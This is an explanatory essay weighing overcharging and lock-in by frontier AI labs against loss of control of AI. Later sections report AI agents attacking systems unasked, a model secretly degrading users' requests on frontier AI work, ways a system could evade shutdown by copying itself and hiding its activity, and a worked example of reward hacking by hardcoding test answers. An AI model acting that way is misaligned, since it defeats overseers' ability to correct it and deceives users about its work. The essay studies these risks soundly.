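# Whether rent-seeking by frontier AI labs or loss of control of AI is the larger threat to technology workers and society

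## What the two threats are and what "larger" could mean

Technology workers and the wider public worry about two threats from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The economic threat is that the few companies able to build the strongest AI models may make customers dependent on them and then charge monopoly prices. The other is that AI systems will escape human control and do harm on a large scale, at worst permanently ending humanity's say over its own future. People who fear monopoly prices often suspect that talk of catastrophe serves the companies' commercial interests, while people who fear loss of control tend to regard high prices as minor by comparison.

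A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. In December 2026 the strongest models on public sale come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, are Chinese and trail by some months. Business customers typically reach a closed model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the lab's computers, and they pay according to use. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026), reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. Investors who pay such a price expect very large profits. How much of those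 profits would be rent depends on what the word means.

### Rent, profit and rent-seeking

Economic rent is income above what a producer needs to keep supplying a good. Bryan Caplan's *What is a Quasi-Rent?* gives the example of a worker who earns $10 an hour but could get only $9 elsewhere, and so earns a rent of $1 an hour. For a company, the necessary minimum includes a normal return on investment, which is what investors could have earned from something equally risky. A company can therefore report billions in profit and earn no rent, if the investment behind that profit was large enough.

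The reward for a successful innovation is harder to classify. Caplan compares a patent holder with a merchant who has a government-granted monopoly on salt. Both charge well above their costs in similar ways, but the patent holder had to invent something first, and the prospect of a high price was the reason to try. Economists call this income a quasi-rent. It looks like a surplus over present costs, but like a necessary incentive once the earlier work is counted. In theory it is also temporary. *The Entrepreneurial Rent* (Henrekson and Stenkula, 2017) describes how success attracts imitators, who push profits back to normal and spread the benefits of the innovation.

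Rent-seeking, in the strict sense, is effort spent on winning or protecting rents through privilege, such as a favourable law. The idea goes back to Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). Economists who measured the damage from monopoly had kept finding very little; two estimates for the United States put it at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national output. They had counted only the purchases that high prices deter, and treated the money that customers overpaid as a transfer from buyers to sellers. Tullock replied that firms use up real resources to secure that transfer. In his essay *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), he imagines a firm that can win a monopoly profit of $100 by investing $99 in driving out its rivals. Its true profit would be $1, and the $99 worth of labour and materials could have made something useful.

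The term "rent-seeking" comes from Anne Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, a study of import licences. Where a government shared out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need to get more licences. Krueger valued the rents from Indian government controls in 1964 at 7.3 per cent of national income, and those from Turkish import licences in 1968 at about 15 per cent of gross national product. These figures equal the waste from competing for the rents only if competitors together spend as much as the rents are worth. Robert Tollison, in *The economic theory of rent seeking* (2012), thinks it more plausible that they spend less.

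Under Tollison's definition, an AI company that develops a better product to win customers is not rent-seeking, however greedy its motives, because the effort creates value. He doubts that the concept applies much to private competition, since rivals in a market usually produce something useful to someone while competing.

Debate about AI companies rarely keeps to this usage. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), for example, describes labs that hoped to "extract rent from their closed APIs" through quasi-monopoly prices, and argues that open models removed the opportunity before the labs could take it. Lobbying plays no part in that story. A better name for the practice is rent extraction: charging customers more than a competitive market would allow, however the seller came by the power to do so. (Some economists use the same phrase for something else, politicians who threaten an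 industry with regulation and collect tribute for withdrawing the threat.)

### Where three kinds of high price fall

A lab can charge far more than a model costs to run without earning any rent, because the price must also recover the cost of training and give investors a normal return. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and found that such costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Suppose that a lab spends $1 billion on a model with one year of commercial life, that its investors require a 10 per cent return, and that customers buy 500 million units of use, each costing the lab $1 to serve. The lab must charge $3.20 a unit to cover its costs and that return. This is more than three times the running cost, but none of it is rent. At a price of $5, the rent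 would be $1.80 a unit. This calculation is hard to apply in practice because outsiders have little basis for estimating the normal return in a risky business, where investors must earn enough from the models that succeed to cover those that fail.

A high price is rent extraction when a customer pays it only because leaving would be expensive. This dependence on one supplier is called lock-in, and the switching cost is the money, time and know-how the customer would lose by moving. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, explain that a company builds a model into its workflows, its fine-tuning (further training on the company's own material), its libraries of tested prompts and the tools that sit on top. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds that staff learn one model's habits, and that this knowledge does not fully carry over to another model.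 Suppose a rival offers equal service for $2 million a year, moving would cost $1.5 million, and the customer plans three years ahead. The current supplier can then charge almost $2.5 million a year before the customer would save money by leaving. The extra amount, almost $500,000 a year, is rent extraction. It becomes rent-seeking when the lab works to protect it through privilege, for example by lobbying against a rule that would make models easier to swap.

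Even the amount extracted can be smaller than one year's bill suggests. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier work on a pattern of "invest then harvest", in which suppliers win customers on generous terms and recoup the money once those customers are dependent. A fair estimate would therefore subtract the early discounts from the later markups. Lock-in also doesn't require a single seller. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) treats it as a feature of particular relationships, strongest where a customer has designed a product around one model's features, and acknowledges that software that routes requests among several models may weaken it over time.

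A rule under which only licensed companies may train powerful models would be the closest thing in AI to Krueger's import licences. A lab that lobbied for such a rule to keep rivals out would be rent-seeking in the full sense. If regulators then bent the rule to serve the labs, that would be regulatory capture. Critics see the labs' safety warnings as rent-seeking of this kind, a charge that Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes and rejects. But a rule's effect can differ from the motive behind it. A licence that legislators adopted purely for safety could still create a rent for whoever held one, and a lab could lobby cynically for a rule that later prevented a disaster.

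### Loss of control

There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees of over 30 countries, use the term only for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be enormously expensive or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader and covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A failure that engineers fixed within a week could count as loss of control under the European definition but would not under the other two.

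Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, sort loss-of-control scenarios by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" does some harm, but less than the economic damage the US government uses as its threshold for a national-level event, and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes it among futures in which people could not regain control, ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

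In its broad sense, loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them, whether for days or permanently. In a relatively contained incident in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. An argument from such an incident to permanent disempowerment needs further steps. Bengio and colleagues name three: systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them access and opportunity.

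Propensity involves misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Misalignment can arise because developers reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Misalignment can also arise because a system learns the wrong goal from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The systems in both experiments were misaligned, but people remained in control of them. Conversely, Stix and colleagues point out that a malfunction could set off a loss of control without any misaligned goal.

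Misuse differs from loss of control because a model that writes malware for a criminal is doing what its user wants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse by people from misalignment of systems, and puts mass unemployment in a separate class of systemic risks, which can arise even when every system works as intended. Job displacement belongs in that class because an employer who replaces testers with software may be getting exactly what the contract promised. It is not rent extraction either, since cheap AI can displace workers at least as easily as expensive AI.

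The boundaries between these categories are blurry. A person can instruct a system to evade control, which makes the event both misuse and loss of control. People can also gradually hand over decisions to systems that never resist them. The Singapore document counts this passive ceding as loss of control, whereas Bengio and colleagues cover only the active kind in their chapter on the subject.

### Who the technology workers are

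The technology workforce contains at least four groups, and a lab's price increase affects them differently. Employees of the frontier labs receive some of the money through their pay and often through shares. At firms that buy models, the employer pays the bill, and engineers are affected indirectly through budgets for tools and staff.

Founders who build products on top of the models are more exposed, because their supplier may also be their competitor. *The Inference Bottleneck* models an arrangement in which one company sells application developers access to its model and also sells its own application in competition with theirs. Such a supplier can practice foreclosure, by denying or degrading an input that its competitors need. These positions can shift quickly. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites the coding tool Cursor as a product that combines models from several developers,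 but SpaceX, the parent of the AI lab xAI, has bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build (DevOps.com, "SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...", December 2026).

Contractors include freelance programmers, outside testers and the people who label or grade data for training. They often pay for their own tools, seldom hold shares in a lab, and can lose work at short notice. One person may belong to several of these groups over a career. The most severe forms of loss of control would threaten all of these groups alike.

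### Five senses of "larger"

One threat can be larger than the other because it is more probable, but comparing probabilities requires specifying an event for each threat. Labs are close to certain to overcharge some dependent customers, and human extinction is not close to certain, but these are the mildest form of rent-seeking and the worst form of loss of control.

A threat can be larger because it is more severe, and severity depends on whose losses count. If a lab overcharges its customers by $10 billion, they lose $10 billion. Society as a whole may lose much less, because most of the money goes to the lab's owners and staff. Society loses the purchases that the higher price deterred and the effort spent securing the privilege that allowed the overcharge. Loss of control at scale has no winners whose gains would offset the losses in this way.

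In a third sense, the larger threat is the one that arrives sooner. That is a reason to address it now, but work on a later threat may need to start just as early. Bengio and colleagues judge that managing loss of control could take substantial advance preparation.

"Larger" could also mean harder to undo. Grey and Segerie stress that after an existential catastrophe humanity could not learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. High prices are easier to reverse, but Tollison observes that monopolists will spend part of their rents on defeating reform.

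Finally, a threat can be larger in the sense that the same effort reduces it more. This sense matters most to someone deciding where to put a year's work or a grant, and it can rank the two threats differently from the other senses. The figures below are invented to show how.

| | Overcharging by labs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 2% |
| Harm if it happens | $60 billion | $50 trillion |
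| Start | next year | in ten years |
| Reversal | new rivals end it after three years | none |
| Effect of a $100 million programme | probability falls to 40% | probability falls to 1.99% |

On these numbers, overcharging is more likely and comes sooner, while loss of control is more severe and harder to reverse. Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected loss of $48 billion from overcharging and $1 trillion from loss of control. Yet the programme prevents $24 billion of expected harm if it targets overcharging and only $5 billion if it targets loss of control. Targeting loss of control prevents more expected harm only if the same money reduces its probability by more than about 0.05 percentage points, a change far too small to observe directly.

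## The case that rent extraction by the labs is the larger threat

Companies are rebuilding their work around a few AI models, and the longer they use one, the more it would cost to switch. Their supplier can then raise the price, or worsen the terms, by almost as much as switching would cost. Customers lose that money every year, and people who make this case believe the losses have already begun, whereas a catastrophic loss of control may never happen. The argument is therefore strongest when "larger" means more probable or sooner. These losses alone don't show that the threat is more severe, so supporters usually point to other uses of the same power, such as shutting out competitors or deciding who may build on the technology.

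### Who puts this danger first

In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning and then an executive at Meta, considered corporate control of AI a far bigger threat than the disasters other researchers warned of, according to Tangermann in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun saw no link between intelligence and a desire to dominate. But he expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge, and he thought a few companies should not own it. His employer had a stake in this argument, because Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models while he argued for open release. Meta has since changed course, launching its Muse Spark model in 2026 without downloadable weights, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* notes.

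Derek Levine, who writes on technology and US-China relations, also ranks concentration first. In Asia Times, he argues that the most serious risk is the "informational power" of a few companies and states, whose personalised systems could leave people without a shared picture of reality. His argument does not involve prices. Andy Konwinski does not rank the two threats. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that advanced AI could endanger civilisation, but objects that fear of this is letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for training and customising models.

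The complaints about money come mostly from executives who sell an alternative. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, warned in June 2026 of companies "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see" (IBTimes UK, *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*). A month later he wrote that businesses were "paying twice" for AI, once in fees and again in the know-how they reveal when they correct a model's mistakes. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells the products Nadella recommends, a private cloud environment and software for switching between models. But Microsoft also stands to gain if the labs do well, since it has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

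Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, claims that chief executives privately tell him they get "no value" from AI tools for which the labs charge too much (Axios, *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*, 2026). Palantir works with OpenAI and Anthropic but also competes with them to be the platform through which companies use AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, agreed with Karp and called the two labs a duopoly.

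Only Karp, then, focuses on overcharging. The others worry about power concentration, meaning control of decisive AI capability by a few people or organisations, whatever they charge. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) connects the two concerns. He argues that a firm governs privately when it settles matters that affect society through terms of service that the people affected can't negotiate. He considers the danger greatest where people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how the provider makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal them. High switching costs help create these conditions and also make overcharging possible. Marciniak adds that concentration alone doesn't violate anyone's rights.

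### From dependence to a higher bill

The market for business AI is already concentrated. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that three companies held almost 90 per cent of a $37 billion enterprise market at the end of 2025. Anthropic had 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. Three sellers can still compete fiercely for new customers, so the argument depends on what happens after a customer has chosen a supplier.

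A supplier can charge a captive customer at most the rival's annual price plus the switching cost spread evenly over the years the customer plans ahead. If a software company plans two years ahead, a rival offers equal service for $1 million a year, and switching costs $600,000, the supplier can charge up to $1.3 million a year. Small changes in the company's situation shift this limit considerably.

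| Situation | Highest yearly price before leaving pays |
|---|---|
| Moving costs $600,000, two-year plan | $1.30 million |
| The company plans five years ahead | $1.12 million |
| The rival pays half the cost of moving | $1.15 million |
| Software that works with any model cuts the cost of moving to $100,000 | $1.05 million |
| Deeper integration raises the cost of moving to $1 million | $1.50 million |

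The loss can recur because the company faces the same calculation at each renewal. After two years at $1.3 million, moving still costs $600,000, and the supplier can charge $1.3 million again. Over ten years the company could pay $3 million more than the rival's price to avoid spending $600,000 once. A company that planned for the whole decade would pay at most $1.06 million a year. But short plans are often sensible in this market because nobody knows which lab will have the best model in five years, and the rival might raise its own price once the company had moved.

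The supplier could also keep the price unchanged and use the same $300,000 a year of slack to impose worse terms, such as slowing the service or keeping the customer's data for longer.

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur think switching costs are minimal for customers who buy only the use of a bare model, because the leading models behave alike and routing software makes them easy to swap. They expect competition to push the price down towards the cost of running the model. That would leave the labs with little profit to set against the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that the industry is expected to invest in infrastructure by the early 2030s. They argue that the labs' best response is to sell products built on top of the models, which customers find much harder to leave.

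Such a product gathers a customer's documents, conversation history and working procedures. Multi-year contracts and prepaid credits add a financial penalty for leaving. Staff may also forget how to do the work unaided. In the extreme case, an agent works in every team of a company and absorbs what each one knows. Unless its maker lets the customer take that knowledge elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapur write, it becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". Much of this is a forecast. They concede that the most valuable business data often sits in older software the labs can't easily reach, and that experienced buyers will demand portability before they sign. How easily customers can leave today, and at what prices, is an empirical question that belongs with the evidence on margins.

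### How know-how ties a customer to one model

A customer can become dependent without signing a restrictive contract. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* shows how, using a two-period economic model with three firms. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, which adapts it into an application such as a coding assistant. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model at a low fee.

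In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be, from good documentation to published weights. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adaptation, and more effort leads to more use. Openness, written η, immediately makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt. Later it also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations.

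The know-how that the deployer's staff build up with the incumbent's model pulls the other way, and in the paper's basic version none of it carries over to the entrant's. If Q is the amount of first-period use and k the strength of the learning, the deployer stays with the incumbent when

k × Q ≥ η

The incumbent keeps its customer if private experience is worth at least as much as the help its disclosures give the entrant. The incumbent knows this in advance and sets its fee and openness accordingly. The figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas for one of its illustrative cases, in arbitrary units.

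| Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | High (2.5) | 1.5 | Entrant |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | High (2.5) | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Incumbent |
| Above 0.24 | Low (0.5) | 1.14 and rising | Incumbent |

When learning is weak, the incumbent can't profitably keep the deployer, so it opens up fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the deployer becomes worth keeping, and the incumbent cuts openness sharply to make the entrant less attractive. When learning is stronger still, the incumbent charges the low fee to encourage heavy use. The experience built up through that use then keeps the deployer from leaving, even though the incumbent has become more open again.

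This result gives mixed support to fears of rent extraction. It confirms that dependence can grow out of everyday use, and that a supplier may withhold useful information to protect that dependence. But the incumbent never raises its fee on the dependent deployer. The paper considers only cases where learning is too weak to keep the deployer paying the high fee once the entrant has arrived, so it does not analyze a late price rise. Dependence is also strongest when the opening price is lowest, so cheap access today is poor evidence against lock-in.

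Forcing the incumbent to be open can help or hurt. In the middle row of the table, a full-openness rule helps because it removes the restriction and leaves the fee unchanged. In the bottom row, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer under the rule, so it charges the high fee instead of the low one. With k at 0.26, the deployer's effort then falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second, and total welfare falls. The trap can disappear if part of the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

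Subsidies can also leave the deployer paying more than it would without them. In a second illustrative case, a government payment of 0.5 per unit leads the incumbent to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, though only over a narrow range of k.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

A lab that sells finished applications has a further reason to exploit its customers' dependence on its models. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, competes with products built on Anthropic's models. One of them was Cursor, which Brookings describes as among Anthropic's best customers. In February 2026, Anthropic also began selling tools for legal and financial work, which put it in competition with other companies that buy its models.

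The labs' contracts restrict customers from competing with them. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". Brookings reads this as covering applications as well as models, so Anthropic could in principle cut off a coding or legal tool that competed with its own. The Google and OpenAI terms it quotes are narrower and cover only competing models.

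Whether a lab gains by using this power depends on how much traffic its rival can move to another lab's model. Suppose the lab earns $40 a month on each subscriber to its own coding tool, and $10 a month on the model access that a rival tool buys for each of its subscribers. If the lab slows the rival's service and 1,000 people switch to the lab's tool, it gains $30 on each, or $30,000 a month. If the rival responds by moving the traffic of 10,000 other subscribers to another lab's model, the first lab loses $100,000 a month, which is more than it gained. If the rival can move only 2,000, the lab loses $20,000 a month and still comes out $10,000 ahead.

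*The Inference Bottleneck* puts this trade-off into a formula. Facing many similar rivals, the provider gives its own application better service when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning customers. It grows with α, the share of an application's quality that depends on the provider's service, and with m, the profit margin on the provider's own application. S is that application's market share, and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the access revenue that the provider puts at risk, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival takes part in the market, and q is the quality of service the rival receives. In this formula η has a new meaning, the sensitivity of rivals' participation to that quality. Rivals are therefore safer when access prices are high, when they readily leave if service gets worse, and when the provider's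 margin on its own application is low.

By the same reasoning, a lab can have a stronger incentive to favour its own products in one part of its business than in another. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from business and API customers, so it had little to gain from degrading their service to promote its consumer chatbot. The incentive is stronger in coding tools, where Anthropic competes directly with its customers. But the paper found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over rival tools.

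The paper's estimates for individual firms deserve less trust than its logic. It puts the gap in service quality that Google would find profitable at about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its own formula can't produce a gap above 0.09 with the values it assigns to Google, including 20 rivals.

A lab can also discriminate by keeping its best model for chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. The partners' rivals can't erode an advantage that comes from a model they can't buy. Yet *The Inference Bottleneck* accepts that withholding a model can benefit society when its capabilities are dangerous. The lab's conduct would look the same to an outsider whether it was protecting the public or favoring its partners.

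### What the labs have actually done

The best-documented episode dates from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model's system card, a technical document, described a hidden safeguard. According to the text quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (work on advanced language models) and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, including by altering the user's prompt. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

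Researchers protested, and within days Anthropic apologised and told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now switch visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that it would give API users a reason.

Anthropic's statements confirm both the secrecy and the reversal, but they don't establish that it meant to hobble competitors. The rule targeted a type of work, no matter who was doing it, so it could have affected a university researcher as easily as another lab. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, still saw a double standard. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI's improvement of itself, the lab with the best model should stop using that model for frontier work and let everyone else use it.

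Anthropic restricted access openly in other cases. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding tool built on its models, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Brookings quotes Anthropic's chief science officer saying that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The remark confirms that the prospective owner mattered to the decision, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic also acted because Windsurf was pursuing the same customers as Claude Code, as Brookings suggests. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own development.

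In each of these cases the target was a rival lab or a company that a rival lab was about to buy. In none of them did a lab cut off an independent application maker just because its product had become too successful. Windsurf comes closest, since its users lost a model they relied on because of a dispute between two larger companies. The episodes show that a supplier can withdraw access quickly and for commercial reasons, which supports the claim about the labs' power over terms, but they provide little evidence about prices.

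Brookings also doubts that a lab's refusal to supply an application maker would work for long while comparable models are on sale elsewhere. If all three leading American labs refused, the developer could still use a Chinese open-weight model. American law would offer the developer less protection, because even a monopolist can often legally refuse to deal with a competitor.

### Learning the customer's business

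*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) gives a more detailed version of Nadella's complaint about paying twice, describing how a lab could learn enough from a customer's use of its models to enter the customer's market. A software firm reveals its code when its programmers ask for help, and a law firm reveals its strategies when it drafts with AI. One employee's requests may disclose little, but a lab that combined thousands of requests could know more about the firm than any single employee does.

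A lab could do this openly, by offering its best model only to customers who let it use their data, or covertly, by breaking its contract or exploiting gaps in the wording. At present, a lab would have to store customer data for its next training run. If future models learn continuously from use, it might not need to store anything, and customers would find the practice harder to detect.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' content without permission, but Dinneen and Vagle consider the promises too vague. Anthropic's terms protect what customers submit and the responses they receive, but may not cover summaries and usage patterns that the company derives from that material. The terms also don't define "train", so they might allow a lab to use the data to build tests or choose new products. Customers could ask for a contract that lists the permitted uses and excludes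 all others, but a firm that badly needs the model may lack the bargaining power to get one.

Other legal remedies are limited. Trade-secret law protects specific information, but much of what a lab could learn is general knowledge scattered across millions of prompts. US antitrust law would probably treat a lab entering its customer's market as added competition. Dinneen and Vagle note, as an early sign of shifting terms, that Anthropic doesn't offer Fable 5 to organisations that insist on zero data retention. Anthropic says that it needs the data for safety work and that it doesn't train on it.

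They have no evidence that any lab is now replacing customers in this way, and they say it is unclear how common the practice is. Some expertise may never appear in prompts, and customers can keep sensitive work on models they run themselves. The labs have an incentive to replace customers and the safeguards against it are weak, but the strength of the argument depends on the labs gaining more market power than they have today.

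### The early-discount objection

Economists who study switching costs, among them Paul Klemperer, have long recognised that suppliers compete for customers before those customers are locked in. In the earlier example, a supplier could expect to overcharge the software company by $300,000 a year for two years. Two suppliers that foresaw this would each give up to $600,000 to win the contract. Ignoring interest, the company would then receive in advance exactly what it later lost. Its bills would look unfair in the second and third years, but the supplier would earn no rent over the whole relationship.

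The objection has some force here, since Narayanan and Kapur say that some of the labs' current subscriptions are priced below cost. But full repayment requires strong competition at the start. If one model is clearly the best for a task, its developer has little need to discount. A supplier will also offer a smaller discount if it isn't sure the customer will stay. If the winning discount is $200,000, the company still ends up $400,000 worse off.

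Discounts also fail to undo the damage that a supplier does after its customers have come to depend on it. *The Inference Bottleneck* calls one such pattern "open early, closed late". A provider at first treats outside developers no worse than its own application team. Once they have built their products around its model, it degrades their service until staying is barely better than paying to leave. Developers who expect this may never start, even when their product would have been worth building. An early discount helps only those who do start, not the people who would have used the products that were never built.

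Lock-in can weaken oversight too. In Burnat and Davidson's formal model, a business customer monitors an AI vendor because evidence of harm helps it win compensation or threaten to leave. When switching costs are high, the threat isn't credible, so the customer monitors less and the vendor spends less on preventing harm. In their worked example, cutting the index of switching costs from 9 to 1 lowers the probability of harm from 0.37 to 0.27. The inputs are invented, but the mechanism gives people who fear unsafe AI a reason to care about lock-in.

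### How large the yearly loss might be

*The Inference Bottleneck* gives a central estimate of $66 billion a year for the welfare society loses to discrimination by AI providers, within a range of $35 billion to $95 billion. Such estimates are rare, and this one's range assumes a loss of $8 to $25 per user, which no one has measured. The estimate covers degraded service but not simple overcharging, which customers also fear.

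A yearly loss of $35 billion, the bottom of that range, would total $350 billion over ten years. The loss would be far smaller if customers could leave within a year or two, and Axios reports that many American companies are already turning to cheaper Chinese models. Narayanan and Kapur think this early period is the time to set standards for moving data and workflows between suppliers. They expect such standards to be much harder to introduce once companies have handed whole processes to one lab's agents.

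## The case that loss of control is the larger threat

People who rank loss of control first can grant that the labs will overcharge their customers for years. They reply that a company which overpays its AI supplier can still sue, switch or press for a change in the law, whereas people who have lost control of AI may have none of these options. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will become able to resist people's attempts to correct or stop them.
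2. Training does not reliably give AI systems the aims that developers intend.
3. AI now speeds up its own development, so safeguards can fall behind.
4. A failure could be global and permanent.
5. People can undo a monopoly through law, new competition or taxation.

Several people who hold this view have worked on the systems they fear. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see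 a familiar fight*).

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, but they disagree with him about the danger of losing control of AI. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

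### How a system could resist correction

An operator who dislikes what an AI system is doing can switch it off, revoke its passwords or retrain it. Switching it off works only if the system runs solely on machines the operator controls. Revoking its passwords works only if the operator knows which accounts it can use, and the operator must notice a fault before deciding to retrain it. A system that could copy itself to other computers, steal passwords and hide what it was doing would weaken all three remedies. Coxon expects that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

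Amodei describes a more specific danger, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers that take orders from one controller. An owner can clean one infected machine, but the others keep running and may infect it again. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in this way and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The swarm he imagines is as misaligned as the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but more capable. It is too early to test this forecast.

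Security specialists object that a breakout from a test falls far short of a takeover. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". In Anthropic's cases, people had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. Engineers know how to prevent such mistakes, and Dinaburg thinks better security may be a more attainable first step than alignment.

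Nidhi Aggarwal, of the security company HackerOne, is less reassured. Defenders developed their methods against human attackers, who need sleep, and she expects that 10,000 agents working together would eventually "figure out a way". Her point makes it plausible that defence will become harder, but it doesn't establish that a swarm could keep control of the internet while governments and companies used capable AI of their own to remove it. Amodei presents the botnet as a worry, and his dates deserve less confidence than his view that agents are getting better at evading control.

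### Why rewarding a measure can teach the wrong aim

Capable AI systems would do little harm if they reliably pursued what their developers wanted, but developers don't write a model's aims into its code. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score stands in for what the developers want. Grey and Segerie call it "specification gaming" when a system satisfies its formal objective in a way that violates the intention behind it.

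*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Amodei and Jack Clark, then his colleague at OpenAI, describes an early case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game was rewarded for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit targets that kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

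A simple calculation shows how training can spread such behaviour. Suppose a coding model tries to fix a bug honestly in 99 out of 100 attempts. In the other attempt, it writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Honest attempts pass the test half the time, and the trick always passes. If each round of training multiplies the relative frequency of each kind of attempt by its pass rate, the odds that the model uses the trick double every round.

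| Training rounds | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% |

A developer who saw only the pass rate would think the model was improving, but the share of attempts that honestly fix the bug would have fallen from about 50 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Careful checking can reverse this. If reviewers catch the trick 60 per cent of the time and give it no credit, it passes less often than honest work and becomes rarer with each round of training. People who fear loss of control worry about what happens when a model's work becomes too long or difficult for people to check. Reviewers then catch fewer tricks, and training makes the ones they miss more common.

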